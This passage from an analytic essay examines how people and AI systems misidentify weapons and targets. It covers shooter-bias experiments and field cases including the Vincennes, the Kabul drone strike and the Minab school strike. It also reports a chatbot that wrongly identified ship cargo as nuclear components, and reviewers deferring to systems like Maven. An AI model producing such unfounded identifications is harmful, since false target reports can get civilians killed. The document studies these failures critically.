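The officers showed as much racial bias in their response times as the civilians did. All three groups took 13 to 16 milliseconds longer to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he was Black. Among the officers from 14 states, this delay and the corresponding delay in deciding to shoot armed White men tended to be larger in bigger cities and in areas with more violent crime. This bias had almost no correlation with how much firearms training an officer had received.

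Correll and colleagues suggest that training lets officers override an expectation that still slows them down. This is plausible, but comparing officers with civilians cannot show how much of the officers' advantage came from training, because the groups differed in other ways. About nine in ten officers were men, compared with six in ten civilians, and officers received $50 for taking part, while civilians received $20. People who see well and react quickly may also be more likely to become police officers.

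### When someone shoots back

Students who shoot the wrong man in a game lose only a few points. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) instead tested police officers who faced return fire, which made them anxious. Anxious officers were more inclined to shoot and aimed less accurately. They also responded faster when the suspect had a gun.

The officers' gaze seemed to stay the same, so Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that anxious officers relied more on their expectation of a threat and less on what was in front of them. Eye tracking is only indirect evidence for this, because an anxious officer could look at a suspect's hands for just as long but take in less detail. But the finding makes it unlikely that the officers shot more because they had stopped looking in the right place.

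Another experiment measured perception more directly, though of distance rather than weapons. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) reports that officers shot an approaching suspect earlier under high threat. When they judged his distance by visual matching, they underestimated it, but threat did not change their estimates. Apparently the suspect looked no closer under high threat, but officers treated the same distance as more dangerous.

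Fear may also make people worse at seeing weapons. Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) tested 81 people in the Boston area two to four months after the marathon bombing. Participants who were given a negative framing of the events did worse at a threat detection task because they were less able to tell threats from non-threats (lower sensitivity), rather than because they were more ready to shoot. Sensitivity fell most in those the bombing had affected most.

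The officers and the Boston participants differed in training and in the source of their fear, so the two results need not conflict. The difference between the results still matters for prevention, because learning to require stronger evidence can correct a readiness to shoot but not a loss of sensitivity.

### Anger and a gun in the hand

Anger has a similar effect. Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno asked people to write essays that made them happy, angry, sad or disgusted, and then to identify objects quickly. According to an interview with Baumann in Northeastern University's *3Qs*, angry participants more often mistook everyday objects such as wallets and cameras for guns. The pattern held across four experiments, and unpleasantness alone did not produce it.

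Anger did not make participants more likely to mistake a gun for a harmless object. If it had only reduced their ability to tell guns from harmless objects, an observer with no initial bias would have made more errors of both kinds. At least part of the effect must therefore be a shift towards answering "gun". Bill Lewinski, who directs the Force Science Institute, considered the study solid but warned against applying it too broadly to police shootings, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Writing an essay about a bad memory certainly provokes only mild anger compared with what a soldier may feel after an attack on his unit.

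Holding a gun may also make people more likely to see one. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole had students hold either a gun-shaped Wii controller or a rubber ball while deciding whether a person on a screen was holding a gun or a neutral object. Colorado State University (2012) reports that most students were more biased towards seeing a gun when they held the gun-shaped controller. The effect did not depend on the pictured person's race. Leaving a gun in the room did not produce a similar effect, which suggests that being able to use the gun mattered more than being reminded of guns.

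Witt's later work supports only part of this. In *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, Witt and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in which participants held a gun or a kitchen spatula. Holding the gun slowed their responses to shoes relative to their responses to guns. However, the effect did not appear in the signal-detection measure of bias, where the original study had reported it. Witt told Medical Xpress (2020) that the new study served as "a replication check and revision to our earlier claims". Attitudes to guns, personality and impulsiveness did not appear to change the size of the effect.

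Recognising a shoe late is much less serious than mistaking it for a gun, unless the person has to act before recognising it. The trial therefore supports the claim that holding a gun has some effect, but the original claim about response bias should carry little weight.

### Lost sleep

Soldiers often have to identify targets after days with little sleep, and sleep loss is one of the few areas in which researchers have tested military participants. Psychologists at the University of Texas tested 49 West Point cadets over two days. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009), sleep loss caused some of them to switch from fast, intuitive categorisation to slower, explicit rules, which made them less accurate. One of the researchers, Todd Maddox, extrapolates from this to a soldier's decision about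 whether someone is an enemy, a civilian or a comrade, but the study did not test that decision.

*The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, by Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, tested 71 Norwegian officer cadets on five moral dilemmas, both when they were rested and when they had slept too little. The cadets' moral reasoning was much worse when they were short of sleep. A tired soldier might therefore identify a person correctly and still make a bad decision about whether to fire.

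An earlier Norwegian experiment, by Larsen in 2001, was closer to battlefield conditions but did not separate detection from decision. Sleep-deprived cadets received an order to fire while live people stood among the targets. Cadets who fired may have failed to notice the people, or may have noticed them and obeyed anyway. Those who held fire may have seen a person, or may have been too exhausted to react. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have needed another group of equally tired cadets who only reported what they saw.

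Sleep loss is also the condition most likely to produce a human version of object hallucination. People who go without sleep for a long time sometimes describe seeing things that are not there. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and none of the experiments above measured how often these hallucinations lead someone to report a weapon.

### Do people see a gun or answer too soon?

A person who calls a wrench a gun may have perceived it as a gun, which Payne and colleagues call illusory perception. He may also have seen a wrench but pressed the wrong key before he could stop himself, which they call executive failure.

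Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from bias, but neither measure distinguishes errors of perception from errors of response. In Correll and colleagues' 630-millisecond game, the decision criterion, c, was 0.27 lower for Black targets. Players may have required less evidence before shooting a Black man, but the figures would be the same if every Black man, armed or not, had looked more threatening by 0.27 standard deviations and the players had used one threshold for everyone. Low sensitivity can likewise come from poor vision or from poor control over the response.

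Payne and colleagues therefore let people answer twice. An illusion should persist in the second answer, while a slip of the hand should be corrected. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one line look longer than another, even to someone who takes their time. Dots had replaced the object on the screen before either answer, so looking at it for longer could not explain any improvement.

In the first experiment, which produced the error rates above, students rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each rushed answer, with no time limit on the rating. They were highly confident after correct answers and had almost no confidence after wrong ones. Their confidence was just as low after errors that matched the stereotype, such as calling a tool a gun after seeing a Black face.

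Payne and colleagues report that a statistical model using these ratings could classify 97% of responses as right or wrong. However, the model seems to have used each student's average ratings for right and wrong answers, so the 97% does not mean that students recognised 97% of their individual mistakes. About 9% of all answers were wrong, but only 6% of the ratings were at the lowest level, so at least three in ten errors must have received a higher rating. The paper's statement that participants "virtually never believed their own mistakes" is probably a little too strong.

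The second experiment tested this more simply. Another 33 students gave a rushed answer, then answered the question "Actually gun or tool?" at their own pace. The probability of identifying the object, D, rose from 0.77 for the rushed answer to 0.97 for the second. Since 1 − D is the sum of the two error rates, the average error rate fell from about 11.5% to 1.5%. The racial pattern in the errors also disappeared. With so few errors left, a small bias would have been hard to detect, but it would also have affected very few answers.

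This is strong evidence that most of these students knew what they had seen. It does not rule out an illusion that lasted a few hundred milliseconds and faded before the second answer, and Payne and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can hardly do so. They cite measurements of brain activity by Amodio and colleagues, in which a signal associated with conflict between responses began to rise before participants pressed the wrong key. *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition* (Payne, 2005) also reports that automatic racial bias was more likely to affect the behaviour of people with poor executive control, the ability to act on a goal while suppressing other responses. A brief illusion would not obviously explain why these people made more errors of this kind.

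The result may depend heavily on how clear the objects were. Four guns and four tools appeared over 192 trials, so each student saw each object about 24 times in the test alone, after a practice round, and had ample opportunity to learn what it looked like. Payne and colleagues expect the cause of errors to change with the quality of the view.

| | Clear object | Ambiguous object |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Failure to control the response | Failure of control and false perception |
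| Plenty of time | Very few errors | False perception |

The experiments tested only the left-hand column of the table. Payne and colleagues think that many real police confrontations belong in the top right, with little time and a poor view. An analyst studying a blurred drone image has more time but still a poor view, so he belongs in the bottom right. If the table is correct, the extra time will not help him much, because he will still see a gun when he looks again.

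A second chance doesn't help someone who has already fired, but the experiment suggests that a short enforced delay before firing could prevent many errors when the object is clearly visible. The delay would help much less when a soldier is looking at a dark shape at the edge of a field.

Later studies have generally replicated the basic effect. In 2007, Correll and colleagues counted about 20 studies with the shooting game that consistently found racial bias in speed and accuracy, although the game's inventors ran many of them. In a doctoral dissertation on the weapon identification task, Laukenmann also describes the effect as reliably replicated but notes that researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

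### Practice, warnings and training under fire

Practice seems to reduce racial bias in shooting errors. In a 2005 experiment by Plant and Peruche, which Correll and colleagues describe, police officers saw faces with a gun or another object on top of them. Over the first 80 trials, the officers were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black targets and spare armed White ones. The bias was no longer statistically significant over the last 80. Because both halves came from the same session, the result doesn't show how long the improvement lasted or whether it would carry over to a moving person in the dark.

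Correll and colleagues also trained a group of college students. They report that training affected the final decision, particularly the threshold for shooting, but may leave people just as slow when a target contradicts the stereotype. This is better evidence of a training effect than the comparison of police with civilians because it does not depend on who chooses to join the police, although it still concerns performance in a game.

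Telling people to ignore an expectation can backfire. In *Best laid plans*, researchers told some participants to avoid using race and others to use it. Both instructions drew attention to race and increased the bias towards the stereotyped answer. A briefing that reminds soldiers not to assume that every man in a village is armed could conceivably have the same effect, although nobody seems to have tested this. Practice with many harmless examples may be safer than a warning.

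Other training targets the effects of fear. In *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011), 27 police officers practised shooting at an opponent, who fired back with coloured soap cartridges at one group but not the other. Before training, both groups shot less accurately when they faced return fire. Afterwards, the officers who had trained under fire no longer lost accuracy. The exercise measured whether officers hit their opponent, not whether they could tell if he was armed, and better accuracy makes an officer more dangerous to an unarmed person he has misidentified.

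Exercises in stopping an action might address that problem. People practise pressing a key quickly but holding back when a certain signal appears. Payne and colleagues believe this kind of control fails under time pressure. In one trial, a fairly short course of these exercises led people to shoot fewer civilians in a simulated shooting task. But the trial did not measure whether participants had become better at stopping, so it is unclear why the training worked. The task also involved no threat, so it is unclear whether the training would work on a frightened person.

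### Students, screens and a fifty-fifty chance of a gun

Many of these participants were students pressing keys in a quiet room, often in groups of 30 to 50. The police studies used more relevant participants, but their largest group had only 124 officers. The West Point and moral reasoning studies tested future officers but did not ask them to identify a weapon. There is therefore very little direct evidence about soldiers who have to identify weapons while tired and under fire.

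The pictures also differ from what a soldier or drone operator sees. In Correll and colleagues' 2007 game, the object took up about 0.2% of the visual field, small enough that players had to search for it, but it always appeared in a still photograph taken from nearby. Thermal and aerial images would show less detail, so more of the errors could come from false perception and fewer from poor control.

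The share of armed people may matter even more. Half of the targets in the shooting games held a gun, so a player who expected one was not being unreasonable. If only 10 in 1,000 people were armed, as in the earlier example of rare targets, an unbiased observer with a d' of 3.5, about the same as the Denver officers, would shoot about 40 unarmed people and nearly all of the armed ones. To make as few errors as possible, he would have to raise his criterion to

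c = ln(990 ÷ 10) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.3

He would then shoot about one unarmed person but fail to shoot three of the ten armed ones. How far a real person would move towards this criterion depends on his orders, his fear and his beliefs about the place. The games give a fair idea of how well people can tell a gun from a phone under time pressure, but their error rates do not apply to a patrol or a checkpoint where most people are unarmed.

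## Investigations of misidentification in the field

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what every picture shows. After a real attack, investigators have to work out what was there, what each person or program reported, and why nobody stopped the mistake. Their evidence ranges from a warship's data tapes to anonymous officials talking to journalists, so some of the causes they name are much better supported than others. Because they mostly study mistakes that killed people or nearly did, these cases cannot show how often identification goes wrong.

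Nobody has publicly documented a strike caused by a vision-language model reporting an object that was not in the image. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involve AI, but one concerned an out-of-date database, one concerned text and intercepted signals, and one concerned a gun-detection system whose model has not been publicly identified.

### An airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the crew fired two missiles at what they believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

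Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data, so his team could compare the crew's reports with that data. The airliner had been climbing the whole time, but crew members had reported that it was descending and picking up speed.

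The mistake seems to have started with an identification signal. One operator reported briefly receiving a code that military aircraft use, although the tapes contained only a civilian code from the Airbus airliner. The military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed there after the airliner had moved on. Fogarty's team concluded that another crew member unconsciously distorted later data to fit the threat he expected, which they called scenario fulfilment.

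The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between first treating the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not display altitude, so he relied on his crew to report it. One of them warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the warning, but the crew kept reporting that the aircraft was descending.

The tapes are excellent evidence that those reports were wrong, but the explanation is less certain because investigators had to infer what the operators were thinking. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (2001), describe a more ordinary problem. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number could have correctly read that an aircraft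 was descending, but it would have been the wrong aircraft. Expectation might still explain why nobody questioned the result. The two explanations call for different remedies, because training against bias would not stop the system from reusing track numbers.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

More time does not necessarily prevent this kind of error. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in an attack on a white Toyota Corolla that US forces believed was carrying a bomb. The intelligence they misread included eight hours of drone video, according to *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023).

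A bombing at Kabul's airport had killed 13 US service members three days earlier, and the military had intelligence that another attack might involve a white Corolla, a very common car in the city. Analysts followed one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. They saw people load it with containers and took these for explosives. The New York Times later obtained security camera footage of Ahmadi and a colleague filling containers with water. The analysts had misclassified objects that were really there.

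Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the official review's findings in November 2021. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. He also said that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one.

Bayes' rule shows how watching for longer can make a wrong belief stronger. Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 9 that a car is carrying a bomb, which is a 10% chance. The driver then makes five stops or loads that would be equally likely for a bomber and for anyone running errands, so the chance should still be 10%. If the analysts treat each of these as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds become

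(1 ÷ 9) × 2⁵ = 32 to 9

or about 78%. After ten such observations, they would be 99% sure. None of the ten needs to look very suspicious, and no single observation would stand out as the mistake in a later review.

Krebs, a law professor, describes three sources of error in aerial video. The equipment has technical limits, such as a narrow view and no sound. Viewers have cognitive biases, including the confirmation bias that Said found in Kabul. The interaction between people and technology also causes errors, because people can lose skills they no longer practise or trust a system too readily. According to Krebs, viewers end up judging a virtual version of a person, and the real person on the ground has no effective way to correct it.

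On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators identified several figures in Gaza as Hamas operatives, but they were all young children. The strike that followed killed four and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation attributed the error to misinterpretation of the drone video.

Krebs analysed four US and Israeli operations from 2009 to 2021, chosen partly because the militaries had released their findings, and acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. All four involved attacks on civilians, so they cannot show how often the same kind of video led someone to call off an attack. Krebs does not argue that forces would do better without the video, but proposes making its limits clearer to decision-makers, showing them when analysts disagree and giving non-visual information more prominence, among other changes. Like Krebs, Said recommended ways to challenge the prevailing view before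 a strike.

### The school in an old database

After Kabul, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. It had cut most of them back by 28 February 2026, when US Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 182.

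The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security. It also had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, reportedly used that listing to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence.

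The building was misclassified because its label, which had once been correct, stayed in the database after the building changed. This was probably not an error of perception, since nobody needed to mistake a playground for a barracks.

Bloomberg's sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who described several missed chances to correct the label:

- An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
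- Planners had little time, because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.
- Some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
- Nobody from a civilian harm team reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve the group.

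Expecting Maven to catch old data is an example of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. People may have trusted a check that Maven was not making. The officials did not know why personnel expected this check. Preparing a list of proposed targets had once taken hours but now took several minutes, so people could easily have mistaken the lack of a warning for a completed review.

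A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the work. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible, but does not establish that the earlier version malfunctioned.

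CNN's sources describe a somewhat different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since some users may have trusted Maven too much when it gave no warning, while others dismissed warnings from a different platform. The difference affects the remedy, because more alerts will not help people who already dismiss them.

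Many people handle a target before a strike, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Like a second model, they help most when they do not all make the same mistake. If five reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing a wrong target, and each used different information, only about 3% of wrong targets would get past all of them. If all five checked whether the target met the rules but took its label from the same old database, every target mislabeled there could pass. Just Security makes this point about legal review, where a lawyer who started from the outdated label would not have discovered the error.

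#### What investigators have established about AI

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether an AI-assisted mapping tool had contributed to the error, though officials had said this was unlikely. It also warns that such a tool could have made an old label look more reliable without creating the mistake.

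A VLM that compared the old label with a recent satellite image might have noticed the playground. Such a check would not have been a dependable safeguard, however, because Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same school as a military objective in most of its trials in the Vals AI test.

The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. Early on, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to the need for further study of failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials intended to wait until after the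 US elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

A UN fact-finding mission found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Hindustan Times reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. These findings concern legal responsibility and do not establish how much Maven contributed.

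The claim that outdated information led to the strike has strong support, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed and several news organisations have reported the same finding from the preliminary inquiry. The claim about overreliance on AI has weaker support, because it comes from anonymous officials who described an unpublished investigation and could not share all of it. Some of them could also have an interest in whether software or their colleagues are blamed.

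### Nuclear cargo on a ship's manifest

In another case from the same war, an AI system does seem to have produced the false identification. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources.

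According to The Indian Express, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this result into an intelligence report and circulated it through the military.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the report as having the standard format of official intelligence, which decision-makers are used to trusting. That format probably made the error harder to catch, because readers who may question a chatbot's answer tend to assume that an analyst has already checked a normal report. The analyst either did not check the identification or checked it and missed the error.

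Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely. Human review caught the mistake, though very late, because more experienced analysts went back to the underlying information. Since a false claim can be consistent, a reviewer who only checked the finished report for consistency could easily have approved it.

The chatbot's error is hard to classify, although the case is often described as a hallucination. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. If the manifest listed industrial pumps that could also serve a weapons programme, the chatbot may have mislabelled a real item. If nothing in the manifest or the signals suggested weapons, it invented the connection. CNN also could not determine whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or a government system, so nobody outside the military can repeat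 the test with the same model.

No account mentions an image of the cargo, so the episode is evidence about text rather than about a VLM misreading a picture. It still matters for target identification because a commander who receives a written report may not know whether it came from an image, a manifest or a language model's guess. The *Battlefield 6* commander had the same problem when it received scout reports without the pictures.

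One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Readers cannot tell from this claim how common such errors are, because it includes neither the number of reports checked nor a description of the other errors. The ship also became news because the operation nearly went ahead. Journalists would rarely hear about errors that analysts caught at their desks, and would not hear about errors that nobody has noticed.

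### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that detects guns in images raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, about a 16-year-old student who was holding an empty crisp packet. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him, but found no weapon.

Omnilert, the company that supplies the system, told the BBC that its own review team had verified the image before sending it to the school district's safety team. The safety team reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not know about the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police.

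Human review therefore failed in two ways. Omnilert's reviewers agreed with the software about the packet, either because they trusted the alert or because the packet looked like a gun. The student said he had been holding it with both hands and one finger out. The district's reviewers correctly concluded that it was not a gun, but the principal did not learn this in time. Better image recognition might have prevented the alert, but it would not have fixed a procedure that let armed police respond to a cancelled alert.

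The packet was a real object, so this was a misclassification. Omnilert sells the product as gun detection for security cameras, which suggests an object detector with a fixed task, but public accounts do not identify the model. The incident therefore should not count as evidence of how often VLMs hallucinate weapons. It shows that one false alarm can bring armed police to an unarmed teenager even after a reviewer has recognised the mistake.

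### Why reviewers agree with a machine

An outsider cannot measure how much the machine's output changed a person's judgement in any of these cases, because nobody knows what that person would have decided alone. Experiments can measure this by asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants control a simulated armed drone. The participants briefly saw a series of images, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian, then saw one of the images again without its symbol. They identified it from memory, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to keep their answer and whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random.

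When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% in their first answers to about 50% in their final answers. They had some reason to follow the robot's advice, because they could not look at the symbols again and could reasonably doubt their memory. Changing their answers would have helped them if the robot had been reliable. The participants were not soldiers, and their decisions had no real consequences.

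Radiologists have made similar errors while the image was still in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale for the likelihood of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

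| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time. Grading a mammogram takes finer judgement than telling a rifle from a shovel in a clear photograph, so the effect on weapon identification could be smaller, though perhaps not by much for a blurred drone image. Both studies used staged AI advice, so their results depend on how much people trust AI, not on how good the models of 2023 and 2024 were.

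Automation bias can remove most of the benefit of having a person check each alert. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, a model raised 9.5 true alerts and 49.5 false ones. Suppose a reviewer working alone would judge 90% of these scenes correctly, but when he sees the model's answer, he accepts it in 60% of the cases where he would have disagreed.

| | False alerts accepted | True alerts accepted | Share of accepted alerts that are true |
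|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer keeps his own judgement | 5.0 | 8.6 | 63% |
| Reviewer often defers to the model | 31.7 | 9.1 | 22% |

When the reviewer defers to the model, he keeps about half a true alert that he would otherwise have rejected, but he lets through nearly 27 more false ones. He makes these errors because he gives up his own answer after learning the model's. He would still score 90% on a test of his eyesight and training.

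A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did this and still changed their answers, so recording a judgement first is not enough. The system would also have to keep the original answer and send disagreements to someone else. In Baltimore County, the search might not have happened if one reviewer's cancellation had stopped the response until another person looked at the image.

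Reviewers also need enough time to disagree with a system's output. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an Israeli intelligence source describes spending 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, a system that identified people by their apparent links to Hamas. He reviewed dozens of targets a day and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. This is only one account, and Lavender's recommendations did not depend on a VLM describing an image. Still, 20 seconds is hardly enough to check a claim's source.

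### What missing records hide

Airwars focuses mainly on the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq by a US strike that may or may not have involved AI. He died on the night of 2 February 2024, when the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine learning had helped to identify the targets, and described using computer vision to find possible threats. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

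When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of it, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes that Moore had described. If the military could not know this, its earlier statement is weak evidence that AI was not involved, because an investigation can find no sign of AI when nobody recorded its use or looked for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that none of them examined the technology used to choose targets.

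The strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi, and the public evidence does not show whether the car was the correct target, so the strike may not have involved a misidentification. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape. A recognition error is therefore possible, but the figure is not evidence that one led to his death.

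There is no documented case of a VLM hallucination leading to a strike, but these gaps limit what can be concluded from that. Such errors may not yet have caused a strike, perhaps because forces rarely use VLMs in strike decisions or because people catch the mistakes. It is also possible that a VLM's false report of a rifle entered a database as text, and investigators later found only the text. The ship case shows how easily this could happen, since the chatbot's claim reached the military as an ordinary intelligence report.

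Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Such a label would have warned readers of the report on the Chinese ship, but to explain an error, an investigator would need the system to have saved the exact image, the prompt, the model's version, its full answer, and the reviewer's judgement before seeing that answer. Without the image, nobody can tell whether the model called a shovel a rifle or reported a rifle in empty hands. The reviewer's first judgement is needed to tell whether he made the same mistake himself or saw the shovel and deferred to the model.

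## How model fabrication compares with human misperception

The inquiry into the Vincennes disaster partly blamed a crew member who had fitted new data to the threat he expected. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in a 2009 book that machines could avoid this kind of error. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn mainly from the book, gives several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It could also have better sensors than a soldier and combine more information in the same time. Arkin expected robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

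Most of Arkin's evidence about soldiers concerns misconduct. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. But a soldier who mistreats a civilian has usually identified him correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about mistaken identity. Arkin also lists better target discrimination, especially between combatants and civilians, among the "daunting problems remaining".

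Vision-language models have no fear, but they make errors much like scenario fulfilment. In the counting experiments, they often repeated a user's wrong number when the picture was crowded, and in degraded video some kept an early mistake after the picture cleared. Such errors require only a strong expectation and too little weight on the evidence against it. Current VLMs therefore show that leaving out fear is not enough to prevent these errors. They do not refute Arkin's claim that robots "need not be vulnerable" to scenario fulfilment, because that claim is about what designers could build.

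Arkin's final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes software with an artificial "conscience" that applies the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Rules like these depend on correct labels. A rule against firing on ambulances does not protect an ambulance that the vision software has labelled a military truck.

His point about self-protection is stronger, because a drone can wait if it loses little by doing so. But its software must then detect that its identification is uncertain.

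### Unreliable compared with whom?

On 26 February 2026, during a contract dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He accepted that they might eventually prove critical to national defence.

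The statement gives no error rate for models or for troops. One reply is that models should be judged against human performance in the same conditions. Arkin likewise wanted robots to outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". By that standard, a model that raises false alarms in 5% of cases could be acceptable where frightened soldiers do so in 15%, but not where they do so in 1%. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a model merely because it makes mistakes, but it does not show that any current model makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

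Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that Waymo trained its cars on millions of miles of driving data and then tested them rigorously, while nobody has done the equivalent for general-purpose models on the battlefield. It also reports that AI-powered drones in Ukraine are less accurate than skilled humans. The drone finding is weak evidence about frontier models, because a drone's onboard software is often much smaller.

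People also disagree about whether matching human performance is enough. In a survey for Arkin's Army project, 66% of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Military participants and policymakers were more likely to favour equal standards than roboticists and the general public. The survey closed in 2007, and its typical participant was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so it is a poor guide to public opinion now.

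### What triggers the error

The most direct comparison comes from Vo and colleagues, who tested 78 people on the altered animals they also showed to VLMs. Each person saw ten animals, five of them with an extra leg. Every picture appeared for the same fixed time, and people then had as long as they liked to choose a number of legs. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers on altered animals were the normal number of legs for that species.

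| Viewer | Correct, ordinary animals | Correct, altered animals | Errors that gave the normal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 93% | 50% | 69% |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 99% | 70% | 58% |
| People, 1 second | 98% | 83% | 83% |
| People, 2 seconds | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Five VLMs, no time limit | 100% | 2% | 96% |

Expectation therefore misled people too, but mainly when they had only a glimpse. The models had the whole picture and no deadline, so a short view cannot explain their errors, and familiarity is a better explanation. In another test, Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question, asking, for example, about "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle". This lowered the average accuracy of two models by about 5 percentage points, and o4-mini's accuracy on chess positions fell from 44% to 16%.

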